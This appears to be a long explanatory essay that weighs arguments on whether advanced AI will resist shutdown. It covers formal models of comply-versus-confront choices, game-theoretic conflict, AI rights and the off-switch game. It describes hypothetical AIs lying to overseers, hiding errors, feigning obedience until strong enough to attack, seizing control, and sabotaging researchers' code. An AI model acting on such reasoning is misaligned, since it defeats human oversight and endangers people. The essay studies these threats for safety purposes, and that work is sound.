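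Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the writers most alarmed about AI, but even they allow for exceptions. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a superintelligent AI would want to survive even without an instinct for self-preservation, because otherwise its goals would probably go unachieved. They apply this kind of reasoning to "almost any goal" and stress the "almost", because they think it possible for such an AI to care deeply about people.

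*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses the term "hypothetical necessity" for something that is necessary only if a given goal is to be achieved. Aristotle's example was a saw, which has to be made of iron to do its work. An agent's survival is likewise necessary only for goals that can't be achieved without the agent.

### What follows when the goal does need the agent

The mathematician Aaron Kingsley Clark gives the most careful recent version of the argument in *The Veto Variable*. The "veto" is people's power to stop an agent or change its goal. Clark writes X* for how much of its goal the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever used that power, and d for the expected loss from its use. If people intervene with probability v and the average loss when they do is L, then d = vL, and the agent expects to achieve X* − d.

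Suppose an AI must transcribe the 100 notebooks in an archive and would finish them all if left alone. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the owners will intervene, which would reduce the total by 60 notebooks on average. The expected loss is then d = 0.2 × 60 = 12 notebooks, so the expected total is 88. If the chance of intervention rose to 50 per cent, the expected total would fall to 70. The same arithmetic would apply if the goal were to win chess games or make paperclips.

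Clark adds that L has to stay fixed when v changes. If the owners began to step in half the time, but mostly for short pauses, so that each intervention reduced the total by an average of 20 notebooks, the AI would expect 90 notebooks. It would do better despite the more frequent interventions because each one did less harm.

The result depends on these conditions:

- The goal needs the agent itself to go on operating for some time, with the goal unchanged.
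- The agent credits intervention with no corrective value. It doesn't expect people to catch its mistakes or to teach it anything about its goal.
- Its preferences are complete, and meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms too.
- The goal does not itself require people to exist and do well.

A goal can mention people without meeting the condition about human welfare. An AI whose goal was to minimize human suffering, for example, could achieve it perfectly with everyone dead, because an empty world contains no human suffering. Clark thinks the goals we would want to give an AI do require human welfare, but warns that training may produce a stand-in, such as a goal of counting smiles. Human intervention may set back even a genuine welfare goal, because overseers sometimes act out of fear of lawsuits or under pressure from competitors. So although such a goal falls outside the general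 result, the AI may still have some reason to avoid shutdown.

Clark says that with its conditions attached, the result is "nearly analytic", meaning close to true by definition. This is a strength, because the result establishes step 2 of the inevitability argument (that the agent counts shutdown as bad) for every agent that meets the conditions, whatever its goal.

Clark's result doesn't establish that the agent will resist, as he concedes in replying to J. Dmitri Gallow. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* found that agents with randomly chosen desires would have only biases towards certain choices, and none towards survival. Clark replies that his result holds for any goal that meets the conditions, whether or not such goals are typical. But he claims only that the agent has an incentive, and doesn't predict that it will act on it. The archive AI would prefer a world in which its owners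 were less likely to step in, but it could gain at most 12 notebooks from such a world. If every way of bringing that world about would lose the AI more than it gained, the AI would have only what Clark calls a regret.

### Goals that do not need the agent

Many ordinary goals fail at least one of Clark's conditions, and the simplest examples are tasks that end soon. Suppose an AI has one page to transcribe by noon, and its owners will switch it off at six. Shutdown is certain, but it won't interfere with the task, which will already be done. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* suggests designing systems to plan over shorter periods so that they have less need to preserve themselves.

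A defender can answer that a short task may take much longer than it seems. An AI that wants to be as sure as possible that its page contains no errors could keep checking it for years, and would have a reason to stay on while it did. This is a real danger in badly specified tasks, but it can be avoided if the goal also specifies when the work is finished, for example after one careful check.

Other tasks take a long time but don't need any particular agent. Russell's robot reasons that *it* must fetch the coffee, whereas its owner presumably just wants the coffee to arrive. If the robot wants only that, and another robot is waiting in the kitchen, switching off the first one doesn't set back its goal. Clark excludes goals of this kind, as well as goals that an agent can achieve by starting a process that continues without it, such as planting an oak.

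How much the agent loses from a shutdown depends on what replaces it. If a new system would complete 90 per cent of the work that the archive AI leaves undone, the loss falls from 60 notebooks to 6, and d falls from 12 to 1.2. A replacement that is a copy of the agent also reduces the loss. Bostrom concludes that because software agents can easily duplicate themselves, keeping one particular copy running need not matter much to them. But an agent like this would still have a reason to mind if its owners planned to cancel the whole project.

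A goal can also include obeying. Suppose the AI wants to transcribe notebooks for as long as the owners want it to. When they sincerely ask it to stop, its job is complete. But an AI whose goal was to avoid disobeying orders could achieve that by making sure nobody gave it any, perhaps by hiding the errors that would make the owners want to switch it off. Thorstad therefore requires a well-behaved agent to comply with shutdown requests and not try to prevent them. A goal of obeying as many orders as possible would be even worse, because every future order would be a reason to stay on.

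Finally, some goals require the agent to stop running. A company might use a temporary program to move confidential files to a new server and then erase itself, along with the last copy of the old password. The program has a reason to avoid shutdown until the files have moved, but after that it would fail at its task if it kept running.

These cases refute the claim that every goal requires the agent to survive, but goals like these may not be typical of advanced AI. A company may pay more for a system that can run its supply chain for years than for one that transcribes a single page. A system's goal fits Clark's conditions more closely as the work becomes longer and more open-ended and the system becomes harder to replace.

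### From a useful means to a plan

Even when an agent's goal meets all those conditions, Thorstad sees two gaps between the goal and what the agent does. One is the problem of mixed goals, which the orchard controller illustrated. Survival may serve one of an agent's final goals without serving the whole set.

Suppose the archive AI could remove all risk of intervention by lying to the staff, but also cares about honesty for its own sake. Lying would gain it an expected 12 notebooks. If it considers lying worse than losing 12 notebooks, which would take only a modest dislike of lying, it won't lie.

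A defender could reply that the stakes may grow while the AI's dislike of lying does not. If the archive held 10,000 notebooks and an intervention meant losing the same share of the work, the AI would stand to gain 1,200 notebooks by lying, and a dislike of lying worth 50 notebooks would no longer stop it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also by Thorstad, calls an extreme version of this problem "rapid swamping", in which an agent could achieve so much of one goal that this would outweigh even the harm of disempowering humanity. Thorstad accepts that such an agent would be dangerous, but says that nobody has given a good argument that we will build one.

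An agent also may not pursue something that would help it achieve its goals. Bostrom's thesis uses the word "implying" to move from the claim that something would help an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad separates the two claims, calling the first Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

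Agents that want to survive can also differ in how far they would go to do so. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Similarly, an AI with a mild reason to keep running might ask its owners for another week. That counts as resistance in the broad sense, since it makes shutdown less likely, but it doesn't threaten anyone. An argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing survival or power almost regardless of the harm to people.

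Thorstad's evidence that real systems have competing values is weaker than his logic. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model could recognize the plan as wrong, but a system can recognize a moral fact without being motivated by it, just as it can recognize a threat without being motivated to resist.

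### More useful than what?

Another objection, raised by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that it's unclear what it means for survival or power to "promote" an agent's goals. The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline to compare against.

Doing nothing doesn't work as a baseline for judging whether an act promotes a goal. Suppose Artie, an academic, has applied for a job and will get it by doing nothing, but will lose it by following up in any way. Doing nothing is the only thing that promotes Artie's goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar problems with other baselines and concludes that whether an act promotes a goal always depends on which alternative act it is compared with.

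The conclusion makes some arguments much less alarming. Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett, who is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he eats people rather than poison. Brett therefore has a reason to eat people, but this should worry his neighbours only if people and poison are likely to be his only options.

Sharadin makes the same point about Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire unlimited resources. Extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. Extreme resources are better than moderate ones only for some goals. If you want a stick of gum from the corner shop, a dollar will do as well as a million. Sharadin also rejects the possible reply that a superintelligent agent's goals will mostly be ones for which extreme resources are better than moderate ones, arguing that we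 have no reason to expect this and that an argument meant to work for any goals can't rely on an assumption about them.

Sharadin's main example is resources, though he says the argument also covers other dangerous behaviour, such as seeking extreme power. The argument also partly applies to shutdown. The archive AI does better if it stays on than if it is shut down, but that doesn't mean it does better by sabotaging the switch than by asking for more time.

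But the defender has a stronger case with survival than with money. A dollar is enough to buy the gum, but a task that needs the same agent for a hundred years will fail if that agent survives for only part of that time. If the owners have refused more time and are about to switch the agent off, it may have to choose between sabotage and failure. That situation is much easier to imagine than Brett's. Sharadin's objection therefore weakens claims about limitless resources more than it weakens the claim that an agent with a long task has reason to stay on. He also points out that a reason can exist and still be very weak, which applies to both claims.

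### Does an agent have to protect its goal?

People can also interfere with an agent by changing what it wants. Bostrom thinks a software agent has even more reason to protect its final goals than to protect itself. A copy with the same goals can finish the work, while an agent that survives with different goals probably won't.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. Bostrom's thesis is about instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues say that abandoning a goal is never a failure to adopt suitable means, because an agent no longer needs the means to a goal it has given up.

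In the forum discussion of Southan and colleagues' *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, when she wants a blue wall, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants one. According to the paper, she doesn't act irrationally at any point.

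The critic replies that there is such a moment, when Marian decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she can see that it won't be unless she presses the button. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that while she still has the goal, she can't have failed at it by abandoning it. But the critic's charge is that, while she still has the goal, she neglects a means she knows to be necessary, not that she has already failed at the goal on the first day.

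I think the critic's case is stronger if we extend the timing argument to shutdown. An agent that is off has no goals either, so by the same reasoning, letting people switch it off would never cause it to fail at a goal.

Someone who wants to finish her novel but refuses the medicine that would keep her alive long enough to do it is surely neglecting a means to her goal.

Other commenters traced the dispute to how an agent scores the future. Suppose an agent will make ten paperclips today whatever it decides. Tomorrow it will make ten more if it still wants paperclips, or ten cakes if it now wants cakes.

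| How the agent scores its options | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to wanting cakes |
|---|---|---|
| It counts today only | 10 | 10 |
| It counts both days by today's goal | 20 | 10 |
| It counts each day by the goal it has that day | 20 | 20 |

An agent that judges each day by today's goal has a reason to protect that goal. It maximizes the sum of V₀(sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world on day t and V₀ is the goal it has now. An agent that judges each day by the goal it has on that day maximizes the sum of Vₜ(sₜ) and has no such reason. One commenter pointed out that this second agent would have a different problem, because it would want to give itself very easy goals.

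Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but he argues that giving one up doesn't violate instrumental rationality. He doesn't predict what AI systems will do. One commenter argued that developers will probably build agents that judge the future by their present goals, since people are roughly like that and current systems seem to be a bit like that. Southan found this plausible, but replied that it concerns which agents we are likely to build, whereas Bostrom's thesis was supposed to hold for superintelligent agents quite unlike any we know.

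Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal can have a reason to let that goal change. In Bostrom's example, an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, because that is the only way to get the deals it needs. The archive AI could face a similar choice. Suppose its owners will scrap it after 10 notebooks unless it accepts a new goal that includes answering visitors' questions. With the new goal, it would transcribe only 70 notebooks, but that is still more than 10, so an AI that cares only about the number of notebooks should accept.

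## Compare resisting with the agent's other options

An agent that counts shutdown as a loss still has to decide how to respond. The orchard controller faced one risky night, but most systems would face the same risk again the next day, and over a long future even a small daily risk adds up to a large expected loss. This accumulating risk is the best general reason to expect resisting to beat complying, and Saklakov (2026) turned it into a formula in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*.

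### A risk that comes back every day

Saklakov imagines an AGI that works under human supervision and can either comply or "confront", which means taking control so that nobody can ever switch it off. Time passes in steps, which we can treat as days. The model has four quantities:

- r is the reward the agent gets for each day it runs, such as the value the archive AI puts on a day's transcribing.
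- p is the probability, each day, that people shut the agent down for good.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, measures how much the agent values tomorrow's reward compared with today's. If γ is 0.99, a reward 69 days away counts about half as much as the same reward today.
- C is the one-off cost of confronting people, including whatever the agent spends or loses in the fight.

An agent that complies gets r today. Tomorrow's reward is worth γ(1−p)r to it now, because it values later rewards a little less and may not be running by then. The next day's reward is worth γ²(1−p)²r, and so on. If shutdown is worth nothing, the series adds up to r/(1 − γ(1−p)).

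An agent that confronts gives up today's reward and loses C. Saklakov assumes that it always succeeds, so from tomorrow it collects r every day without risk. Confronting is therefore worth γr/(1−γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, complying is worth about 50.25r and confronting is worth 99r − C. Confronting is therefore the better option if C is below about 48.75r. This agent would give up almost 49 days of reward to get rid of a 1 per cent daily risk.

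The figure is so high because the risk of shutdown never goes away. If the owners decided only once, tonight, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown and no risk afterwards, complying would be worth 99.01r. The agent would then do slightly better by complying than by confronting them, even if confronting them used no resources.

Patience strengthens the case for confrontation. As γ approaches 1, the value of complying levels off at r/p, here 100r, while the value of confronting grows without limit. So a patient enough agent will confront despite any fixed loss from doing so. Saklakov concludes that without strong alignment or extraordinary outside controls, a powerful AGI with long-term goals "will default to a confrontational strategy".

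In four of Saklakov's six sample cases, the agent does better by complying, even though none of the six includes a reward for shutdown. These results are less one-sided than the paper's proposition that a misaligned agent has a positive incentive to take over unless its reward function is "pathologically constructed to prefer being shut down".

### The same belief with different decisions

In every row of the table below, the agent correctly believes that people will shut it down with probability 0.01 each day. The top two rows and the bottom row use Saklakov's model unchanged, and the others extend it. γ is 0.99 except where noted.

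| What changes | Value of complying | Value of confronting | When confronting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.25r | 99r − C | C below 48.75r |
| The agent is less patient (γ = 0.9) | 9.17r | 9r − C | Never |
| Confronting succeeds with probability q, and failure is worth nothing | 50.25r | 99qr − C | q above 0.51 if C = 0, or above 0.61 if C = 10r |
| Being shut down is worth 50r to the agent | 75.1r | 99r − C | C below 23.9r |
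| Being shut down is worth 100r to the agent | 100r | 99r − C | Never |
| The agent gets only a tenth of r per day under supervision | 5.03r | 99r − C | C below 94r |
| The agent is "aligned" (C is enormous) | 50.25r | Far below zero | Never |

The less patient agent values a reward a week away about half as much as one today. It won't give up even one day's reward to make its future safe.

The row with q drops the assumption that confronting always works. Saklakov concedes that controls could remove the incentive to confront if they made success unlikely enough. How unlikely depends on the agent's patience. With γ = 0.999 and no cost, the agent would try a takeover that had a 10 per cent chance of working.

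The next two rows give shutdown a value, S, which the agent receives on the day people switch it off. Complying is then worth (r + γpS)/(1 − γ(1−p)). An agent with γ = 0.99 would get 100r from running forever undisturbed. If S is also 100r, the agent is indifferent between running and being off, and it complies however little reward it must give up to confront people. Some engineers have tried to design agents with this indifference. If the agent gives up nothing to confront people, it complies only when S is at least about 98r, so an agent that values being off half as much as running will still confront them when it gives up little by doing so.

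The row about supervision strengthens the case for resistance. Saklakov gives the agent the same daily reward before and after it takes control, but an agent whose goals differ sharply from ours might get very little of what it wants while it works for us. It would then accept far greater losses, or far worse odds, to get free.

Saklakov's aligned agent has a reward function that heavily penalises harming people or seizing power. In the model, the penalty for confrontation is so large that no gain could outweigh it. The agent can be as patient as the one in the top row and know as much about the off switch, so the two differ only in their preferences. The theorem that such an agent never confronts people follows almost immediately from how Saklakov describes the agent, so the theorem doesn't help anyone build one.

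### Options between obeying and taking over

Saklakov compares a policy of confronting people at once with one of complying forever. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, makes a more general comparison between an AI's best "rogue" option and its best non-rogue option. A rogue option is a way of gaining power that people did not intend the AI to have.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who is thinking of stealing from her company by hacking into its payment system. Like Thorstad with the bank, she may want the money but object to the method. She may also fear being caught or be happy enough with her salary. An AI's choice about whether to resist can depend on the same things.

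A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, was more pessimistic about the peaceful alternative. The commenter expected almost no overlap between such an AI's values and ours, and guessed that the AI would value its best peaceful option at "very close to zero". If that is right, the supervision row is the realistic one.

Carlsmith also explains that much writing on AI risk skips this comparison because it assumes a superintelligent AI that could easily take over the world by many different routes. Such an AI wouldn't need to worry about failing, and if it objected to one route, it could probably find another. It would therefore choose to take over if it even slightly preferred a world it controls to its best alternative. Carlsmith finds this situation disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but not obvious, since the first superintelligence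 would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs, some of them guarding it.

An agent can also comply now and attack later. Saklakov leaves this option out by assuming that neither the cost of attacking nor the chance of success changes with time, and notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting helped. Suppose the patient agent has a 50 per cent chance of success if it attacks today but is certain to succeed if it waits 20 days, and attacking has no cost in either case. Attacking today is worth 49.5r, and complying forever is worth 50.25r. Complying for 20 days and then attacking is worth about 83r, even allowing for the risk that people shut the agent down first. So an agent may comply because it is still weak, and an overseer who sees it obey for 20 days can't tell whether it prefers obedience or is waiting to attack.

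### When people are choosing too

So far p has been a fixed number, but people decide whether to press the switch, and their decision may depend on what they expect the AI to do. Saklakov therefore adds a game in which people either trust the AGI or pre-empt it by shutting it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. People do best if they trust an AGI that cooperates and worst if they trust one that fights.

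The result depends on Δ, the value of confronting minus the value of complying. If Δ is negative, an AGI that people trust does better to cooperate, and people do better to trust an AGI that cooperates, so neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). If Δ is positive, an AGI that people trust does better to fight. People can work this out, so they pre-empt. Under Saklakov's theorem, stable peace is possible when Δ is negative but not when it is zero or positive.

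The theorem is slightly too strong when Δ is exactly zero. An AGI that would gain nothing by fighting has no reason to switch, so peace is still an equilibrium by the usual definition, although a fragile one. A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace. If people are going to attack, the AGI may do better to fight back than to accept shutdown, and if the AGI is going to fight, people do better to attack. Each side could then attack simply because it expected the other to. Saklakov accepts that people might strike an AGI that didn't want to fight, because they couldn't be sure that it didn't.

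Fear of being attacked can make attacking rational. The less patient agent in the table complies when the daily risk of shutdown is 1 per cent. Suppose it learns that its owners have become frightened and will shut it down with probability 0.5 each day. The value of complying falls from 9.17r to 1.8r, while confronting is still worth 9r − C, so the agent should confront them if C is below about 7.2r. If the owners foresee this, they have a reason to act sooner, which raises p again. Axiom's benevolent AGI reasons in a similar way when it strikes because governments are preparing to destroy it.

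Recognition plays its strongest role in the argument here, because the agent's beliefs change its decision while its preferences stay the same. But people have more than two options. They can also improve security so that a takeover would probably fail, which lowers q without creating a new threat to the AI.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that humans and capable AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. They begin with a company that owns its AI and wants all the value the AI can produce. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the company has a strong incentive to turn it off or reprogram it, and the AI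 has a strong incentive to prevent this.

In their model, an "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that could stop people from pursuing their goals. A side that chooses "ignore" carries on with its own projects.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
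| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters. That order depends on their assumptions about conflict, such as that a successful attacker gains resources the loser would have used, and that striking is better than having to defend. If a one-sided attack were so destructive that the winner got 2,500 instead of 5,000, an AI that expected the other side to stay peaceful would do better to stay peaceful too, and get 3,000. The game would then be an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other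 does.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an assurance game and chicken are also possible models. In chicken, each side would rather back down than fight an opponent who won't. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it applies to many human conflicts and partly because it is the hardest to escape. That choice is sensible for planning safeguards, but it can't show that conflict is inevitable.

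*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a proposal to use the assurance game instead, in which humanity's best move is to surrender first if the AGI is likely enough to have cooperative motives. The paper objects that a game with one turn each is too simple to represent relations between people and AI. It favours building a relationship in which each side looks after the other's interests, and stresses that people could no longer enforce any arrangement once AGI surpassed them.

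Even within the prisoner's dilemma, the best option depends partly on the law. Threatening an AI with punishment does little if it already expects its owners to delete it. Salib and Goldstein therefore consider giving it something to lose, starting with a right not to be deleted or have its goals rewritten. In their example, if the owners exploited an AI with this right and it obeyed, it would get 1,500 and they would get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking them.

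This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack paid 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obeying as good for the AI as fighting. That would leave them with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since keeping it would cost people money every year.

Salib and Goldstein favor letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract in which an AI promised never to attack humanity would be worthless, because if the AI broke it, there might be no courts left to enforce it. But an AI could repeatedly make smaller deals, such as trading a new vaccine for computing time. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and each one leaves both sides better off. Attacking would forfeit the gains from future trade, so an AI that expects those gains to be large enough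 has a reason not to attack.

This depends on people having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein limit their model to AIs of roughly human ability, give or take a wide margin. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us. They think people could still remain useful for a long time, though, if AI labour became so valuable that AIs preferred to leave less valuable work to us.

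### Why not strike a deal?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that many explanations of war are incomplete because they show only that a leader expected to gain more than they would lose by fighting. War destroys things, so both sides would be better off if they could reach the same result without fighting. A good explanation has to account for why they didn't. Likewise, anyone who says that a rational AI must fight has to show that fighting would be better for the AI than surrendering or accepting any deal it could get.

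In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to AI. Suppose an AI and a group of humans both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI will win everything with probability 0.6, and each side will lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the humans. The AI prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and the humans prefer any share above 0.3. So any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both.

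The width of that range equals the combined losses from fighting and doesn't depend on how powerful the AI is. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move up to between 0.7 and 0.9, but it would still exist.

An AI and its owners could compromise over shutdown, even though a machine is either on or off. They could agree on a later date, or on a successor that would finish the AI's project. Fearon thought disputes that rule out compromise are rarer than they look, because the parties can usually take turns, draw lots or offer something else in compensation.

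An AI may get a later shutdown date only by threatening to fight, so a deal of this kind differs from accepting shutdown. The model gives us reason to doubt that violence is inevitable, but it doesn't imply that the AI will obey.

### How bargaining fails

Fearon found two convincing explanations of why rational opponents still fight. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to mislead. Suppose the AI thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while people think its chance is 0.5. The AI expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the pot from war, so it will demand at least that much. People expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so they will concede at most 0.6, which is too little for a deal. With these costs, bargaining fails whenever the AI's estimate is more than 0.2 higher than people's estimate.

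The AI could try to settle the matter by revealing what it can do. But people might not believe it, because a weak AI would have an incentive to bluff. And if a strong AI revealed a hole in their defences, they could then fix it.

Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between people and AI than between countries. Nobody has fought such a war before, and scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of who would win one. People may also be overconfident. If they think AI can never be more than an obedient tool, they will put their own chance of winning at 1 and concede at most 0.1.

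In this case, skill at estimating the odds makes peace more likely. If both sides estimated the odds accurately, and each knew that the other had, they would no longer disagree.

Fearon's other explanation applies even when both sides have perfect information. Sometimes both can see a deal that is better than war, but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.9 next year, and a war costs each side 0.1. If people attack now, they expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they keep the peace, the AI could give them all of this year's pot. But next year it could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it would leave them at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to people, so they attack.

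A binding promise that gave people 1.4 over the two years and the AI 0.6 would have left both better off than a war, which is worth only 0.5 to the AI. But a stronger AI could break the promise next year, and everyone knows it. The AI may also anticipate people's attack and strike first.

As Goldstein argues, AI seems especially prone to this problem because its abilities may jump suddenly, leaving a negotiator little time to adjust. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down, and treats the advantage of striking first as another commitment problem. In the first example, the AI would win with probability 0.6 whoever moved first. If it would win with probability 0.75 by striking first but only 0.45 if people did, it would hold out for 0.65, but people would concede at most 0.55. Either side could promise not to strike, but each would gain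 by breaking that promise.

The off switch is particularly hard to bargain over because it creates a commitment problem. An AI that accepts a working switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, since people can then threaten to use it. Goldstein compares this to Israel's conflict over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage in any future fight.

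If fighting starts, it may also be hard to limit. Countries at war often observe boundaries that both sides can recognise, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities or civilians, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for an AI's restraint. The war might therefore become total even if both sides would prefer to limit it.

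These are good reasons to take the risk of conflict seriously, and they apply even if both sides are rational. But they depend on circumstances that people can change, for example by measuring AI abilities better or slowing their growth, both of which Goldstein recommends.

The bargaining model applies least to the kind of AI that people who think resistance is inevitable usually have in mind. Goldstein excludes systems dramatically stronger than humanity, since people who step on an anthill do not negotiate with the ants. If such an AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, it has little to gain from a deal. The case for resistance is then strongest, but only if people stand in the way of something the AI wants.

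### An AI that fears its own successor

Recognising a threat can also give an AI a reason to hold back. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) applies the reasoning of writers on AI risk to the AI itself, arguing that if a smarter AI with different goals would be dangerous to people, it would also be dangerous to the AI that built it. These writers often expect a capable AI to improve itself, since greater ability is useful for almost any goal, but this danger is a reason not to.

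Salib illustrates the danger with an AI that its developers reward for making paper clips. During training it always made them by bending metal, so it came to value the bending, not the paper clips. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting the clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, as the developers wanted, but this is a disaster to the first AI because the successor will use the world's metal for casting instead of bending. An AI that foresees this will not build the successor.

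Real systems have made the first of these mistakes. Salib describes an AI that learned to open locked chests with keys in a virtual world. It received rewards only for opening chests, but keys were scarce during training, and it learned to value them too. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key it could find before opening the last chest.

Whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to see the danger in doing so, and to make sure that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. If the AI learns to control its successors' goals before it notices any danger, it can improve itself without pausing. But Salib thinks the danger is the easiest of the three to grasp, since most people understand it well enough to follow a *Terminator* film, while nobody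 has worked out how to control a more capable system's goals. If so, the most likely result is an AI that could improve itself but chooses to wait.

The argument has exceptions. An AI might build a successor because it feared a rival would do so first, although Salib thinks AIs could avoid such races more easily than people can, perhaps by showing one another their code. An AI might also run its existing program on faster hardware, which is less likely to change its goals. The argument doesn't cover people who use AI tools to build better AI, since those tools aren't choosing whether to improve themselves.

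It also assumes that the AI wants to protect its present goals, but Southan and colleagues deny that rationality requires this. If an AI does want to protect them, the same fear that keeps it from improving itself can turn it against its developers. When people build a more capable model, they may stop running the old one, and the new one may not share the old one's goals. Salib suggests that an AI in this position might corrupt the researchers' data or put bugs in their code.

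## Ask what the agent could learn from those who want to stop it

People usually switch a machine off for a reason, often because it is doing something wrong. Saklakov's basic model leaves this out. It gives shutdown a fixed probability each day, like a power cut, so the agent can learn nothing about its work from being shut down. But a person who wants to switch the agent off may know something it doesn't, and an agent that cares about what that person knows may do better not to interfere.

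The benefit an agent expects from being stopped or corrected when it is wrong is the corrective value that Clark's result assumes away.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled corrective value with one robot and one human. The robot's only goal is to give the human what she wants, but it isn't sure what that is, because she can't write her preferences down in full. It has a plan in mind and moves first, with three choices:

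- It carries out the plan at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch.
- It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
- It tells the human the plan and waits. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose an AI runs a farm and is thinking of draining a pond. If the farmer just wants more grazing land, draining the pond is worth +10 to her. If she is fond of the newts that live in it, draining it is worth −20. The AI thinks the first has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3.

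If the AI drains the pond at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a farmer who always judges correctly, she approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human like this, deferring is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Its advantage over the next best choice is the expected benefit from the good cases (here 7) or the expected harm from the bad ones (here 6), whichever is smaller, so here it is 6.

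The farm AI correctly expects the farmer to switch it off with probability 0.3. If a thunderstorm would instead knock it out with the same probability before it could start, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the AI should drain the pond before the storm arrives. Its goal and its chance of being off by evening are the same in both cases, but it should allow the farmer's shutdown because that comes when its plan is bad, while the storm strikes at random.

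A defender of the inevitability claim can rightly object that the game gives the robot a cooperative goal from the start. A paperclip maximiser in the same position would learn only that the farmer dislikes paperclips, which wouldn't give it a reason to stop. So the game doesn't show that capable agents in general will defer, but it is another coherent case of an agent that fully recognises the threat and has good reason not to resist.

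### When people make mistakes

Suppose the farmer sometimes misjudges, making the wrong decision with probability e whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, as long as e is below 6/13, about 46 per cent, so the AI should defer even to a farmer who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

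Its tolerance shrinks quickly as it grows more confident. In the table below, a good plan is always worth 10.

| Chance the plan is good | Harm if it is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
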